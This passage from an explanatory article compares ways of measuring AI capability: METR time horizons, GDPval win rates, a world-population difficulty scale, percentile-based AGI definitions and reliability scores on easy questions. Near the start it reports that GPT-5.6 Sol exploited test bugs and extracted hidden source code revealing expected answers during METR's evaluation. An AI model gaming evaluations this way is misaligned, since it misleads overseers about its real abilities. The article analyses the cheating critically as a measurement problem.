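METR's older suite had few tasks long enough to test the newest models, and Cotra notes that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting a mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

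METR (2026) gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated when tested in June. It exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in that setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. Reading the answer doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

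Errors in the human completion times also carry over into the horizons. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that an error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours. METR's averages leave out people who failed, and including them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much safer to quote than any one model's horizon.

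Equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Percentiles similarly exaggerate progress in the middle of the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims about the size of an improvement always depend on the measure.

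### From checkable tasks to a day's work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

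OpenAI's figures from its own staff show a similar gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that employees gave them in October, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours on employees' tasks, far below the work week on METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from an index of other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but that cannot fully explain a gap this large. Employees' requests are messier than METR's tasks and rely on context that the model may not have. The horizon is growing at both companies and on METR's suite, so the measures differ mostly in how long it is and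 how fast it is growing.

### Winning against a professional

GDPval, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025, compares models' finished work with that of people. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their jobs, along with the document, spreadsheet or design that a person had produced for each. Others in the same occupation then saw the human's version and a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

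A "matched or beat" rate counts ties in favor of whichever side it describes. If a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons with professionals, ties 13 and loses 52, its rate is 48%, but the professionals' rate is 65%. Readers need separate figures for wins and ties to tell who is ahead.

A win rate is close to a percentile, like OpenAI's persuasion score on Reddit replies, so it has the same ceiling and the same dependence on the reference group. It also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Two models could each win half of their comparisons, with one losing the rest because of poor formatting and the other because it left a zero off invoices.

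Each GDPval task also comes with its instructions and files, while in an office somebody first has to work out what the client wants. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work instead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That is one organisation's standard for one kind of work, but an employer would want to know whether a model meets such a standard. A model can produce better work than most professionals on a self-contained task and still fall short of what an employer expects of its staff.

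### A scale for the whole of humanity

Romero and colleagues want to replace shifting reference groups with a single one, the world's population. They rate a question by the share of people who would answer it correctly. The scale is logarithmic, so a question's level rises by one each time that share falls by a fixed factor. If the factor is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. If a model could handle level 2 questions in law and level 1 questions in planning, the two results would be in comparable units, with no need for separate reference groups such as bar candidates or Codeforces users.

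One example comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The question gives a formula for a man walking, *n* / *P* = 140, where *n* is steps per minute and *P* is the length of a step in metres. Pupils must find the walking speed of Bernard, whose step is 0.80 metres. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, which is 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. In the PISA sample, 19% of pupils got it right.

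If everyone in the world did as well as those pupils, the question would be at level 0.72, since −log₁₀(0.19) = 0.72. But the world includes small children, people who never went to school and adults who have forgotten their algebra, and nobody has tested a representative sample of everyone. Romero and colleagues therefore describe the pupils and the question to a language model, give it the 19%, and ask what share of all people would succeed. They use five models and 27 wordings of the request. They don't print a world figure for Bernard's question, but an estimate of 10% would put it at level 1, and 5% at level 1.3. The paper also uses two versions of the formula that differ by half a level, so the original 19% can give either 0.72 or 1.22.

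The scale's weakness is that it rests on estimates from language models. Romero and colleagues could check these only on smaller extrapolations, by giving the models one subgroup's results and asking for the full sample's. The models did very well on a set of reasoning puzzles, with an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, but on the TIMSS school tests the average error was 12 to 16 points. Their TIMSS estimates were worse than the subgroups' unadjusted rates, correlating with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

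The quality of the estimates also depended on the country. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia. It was about 0.02 for another group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so for these countries the estimates gave almost no information about which questions were harder. Extrapolating to the whole world requires good estimates for populations like the second group. An error of 15 points either way would put Bernard's question anywhere from level 0.47 to level 1.4.

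The levels aren't equally spaced across abilities. Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for each ability, which is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each level. The base was about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for the volume of material a task involves. For spatial reasoning it was only 1.26, so moving up five levels would cut the share who succeed by a factor of about three. They propose adjusting the levels for this. A common reference group is a good idea, but until somebody tests more of the world's people, an exam's own score distribution is better evidence for that exam.

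### Percentiles as definitions

Some researchers use percentiles to define goals rather than report results. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented *Levels of AGI*, a framework for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The framework also separates narrow systems from general ones, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow.

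DeepMind's levels are ambiguous in the same way as OpenAI's bar exam claim, because "skilled" doesn't specify which people. On the bar exam, GPT-4 would be competent compared with first-time candidates (62nd percentile), roughly expert compared with February's candidates, and not quite competent compared with those who had just passed on their first attempt (45th percentile). However, the levels describe performance on a range of tasks, so no single exam could determine a system's level.

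DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowing how far to trust one's own thinking), and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Testers would give unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

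A system above the median on all ten faculties would, in the paper's description, match the cognitive abilities of at least half of the sample. But if people's scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Someone with that profile would therefore be an unusually good all-rounder, not a typical adult.

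So far the framework has no scores for real systems, only three hypothetical profiles. Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests. They also warn that testing abilities separately can't replace testing a system in the job it will do.

Forecasters also use percentiles to define milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. Because the question covers every such occupation, the date depends on the last one in which AI passes the mark. If AI passed it in 99 occupations in 2030 and in the hundredth in 2048, the answer would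 be 2048, though most office work would have changed long before. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before several generations of stronger models came out.

### Getting it right every time

These measures mostly test the upper limit of what a model can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tests how often a model makes mistakes on tasks that people find easy. The 544 questions include counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answers every question six times.

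The single-try score is the share of all answers that are right. The stricter score is the probability that, when four of the six answers to each question in a family are drawn at random, all 16 are right. A single mistake lowers this score sharply. If a model answers 23 of a family's 24 attempts correctly, one question has five right answers out of six. The chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is 5/15, so the model scores 33% for that family.

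The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict measure, which requires a model to be right every time, they averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The strict measure also showed larger differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 on the strict measure. About 73% of wrong answers were errors in seeing, such as miscounting objects. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its strict score in mathematics and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but in vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

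The test doesn't show whether people are more reliable than the models, because it didn't measure people's consistency. Four people answered each family's original question once, without tools, and weren't given the variants. They got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The selection of questions also favors people in two ways. Kelly and colleagues kept only families whose original question at least three of the four people had solved, and every question had made at least one earlier model fail. The 86% is therefore a score on known weaknesses, and everyday questions would produce fewer errors.

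The exam is most useful for showing that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how often models get it wrong. Across 19 kinds of task, models tended to do better on those people found harder, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models often miscounted objects, a mistake people rarely made.

### Who needs which number?

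A newspaper reader mainly needs a claim that is hard to misread. "Finishes half of the software tasks that take a newly hired engineer 12 hours" is better than "top 10%" because it gives the type of work and the failure rate. But readers can still mistake the 12 hours for how long the AI works by itself, an error METR corrects on its own page. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share METR's chart, often as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Putting an everyday example of failure beside the impressive figure would probably help, and Humanity's First Exam has plenty. A level on a world scale would need too much explaining.

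For an employer, the useful measures are the AI's success rate on the firm's own tasks and the time needed to check its work. If a task takes an employee two hours, checking the AI's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the employee redoes any failures, then at a 50% success rate the average time is 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 minutes, which saves 40. The AI saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six, provided the checker notices every failure. Where nobody checks, as with automatic replies to customers, the strict score from Humanity's First Exam is more relevant, because an error rate of 2% per step gives only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Firms can use GDPval to choose which occupations to try first.

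A regulator worried about misuse needs to know whether a model can ever succeed when testers try hard to make it, rather than how reliably it succeeds, because somebody trying to build a weapon can ask a hundred times and keep the one answer that works. Averages and 50% time horizons can hide this. The measure also needs to hold up when a company disputes it. A legal limit of, say, 100 hours would have been useless for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon was under or over it depending on how METR treated cheating. The unpublished tasks and independent audit that Burnell and colleagues require would help. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, and it warned the public not to treat the result as formal oversight.
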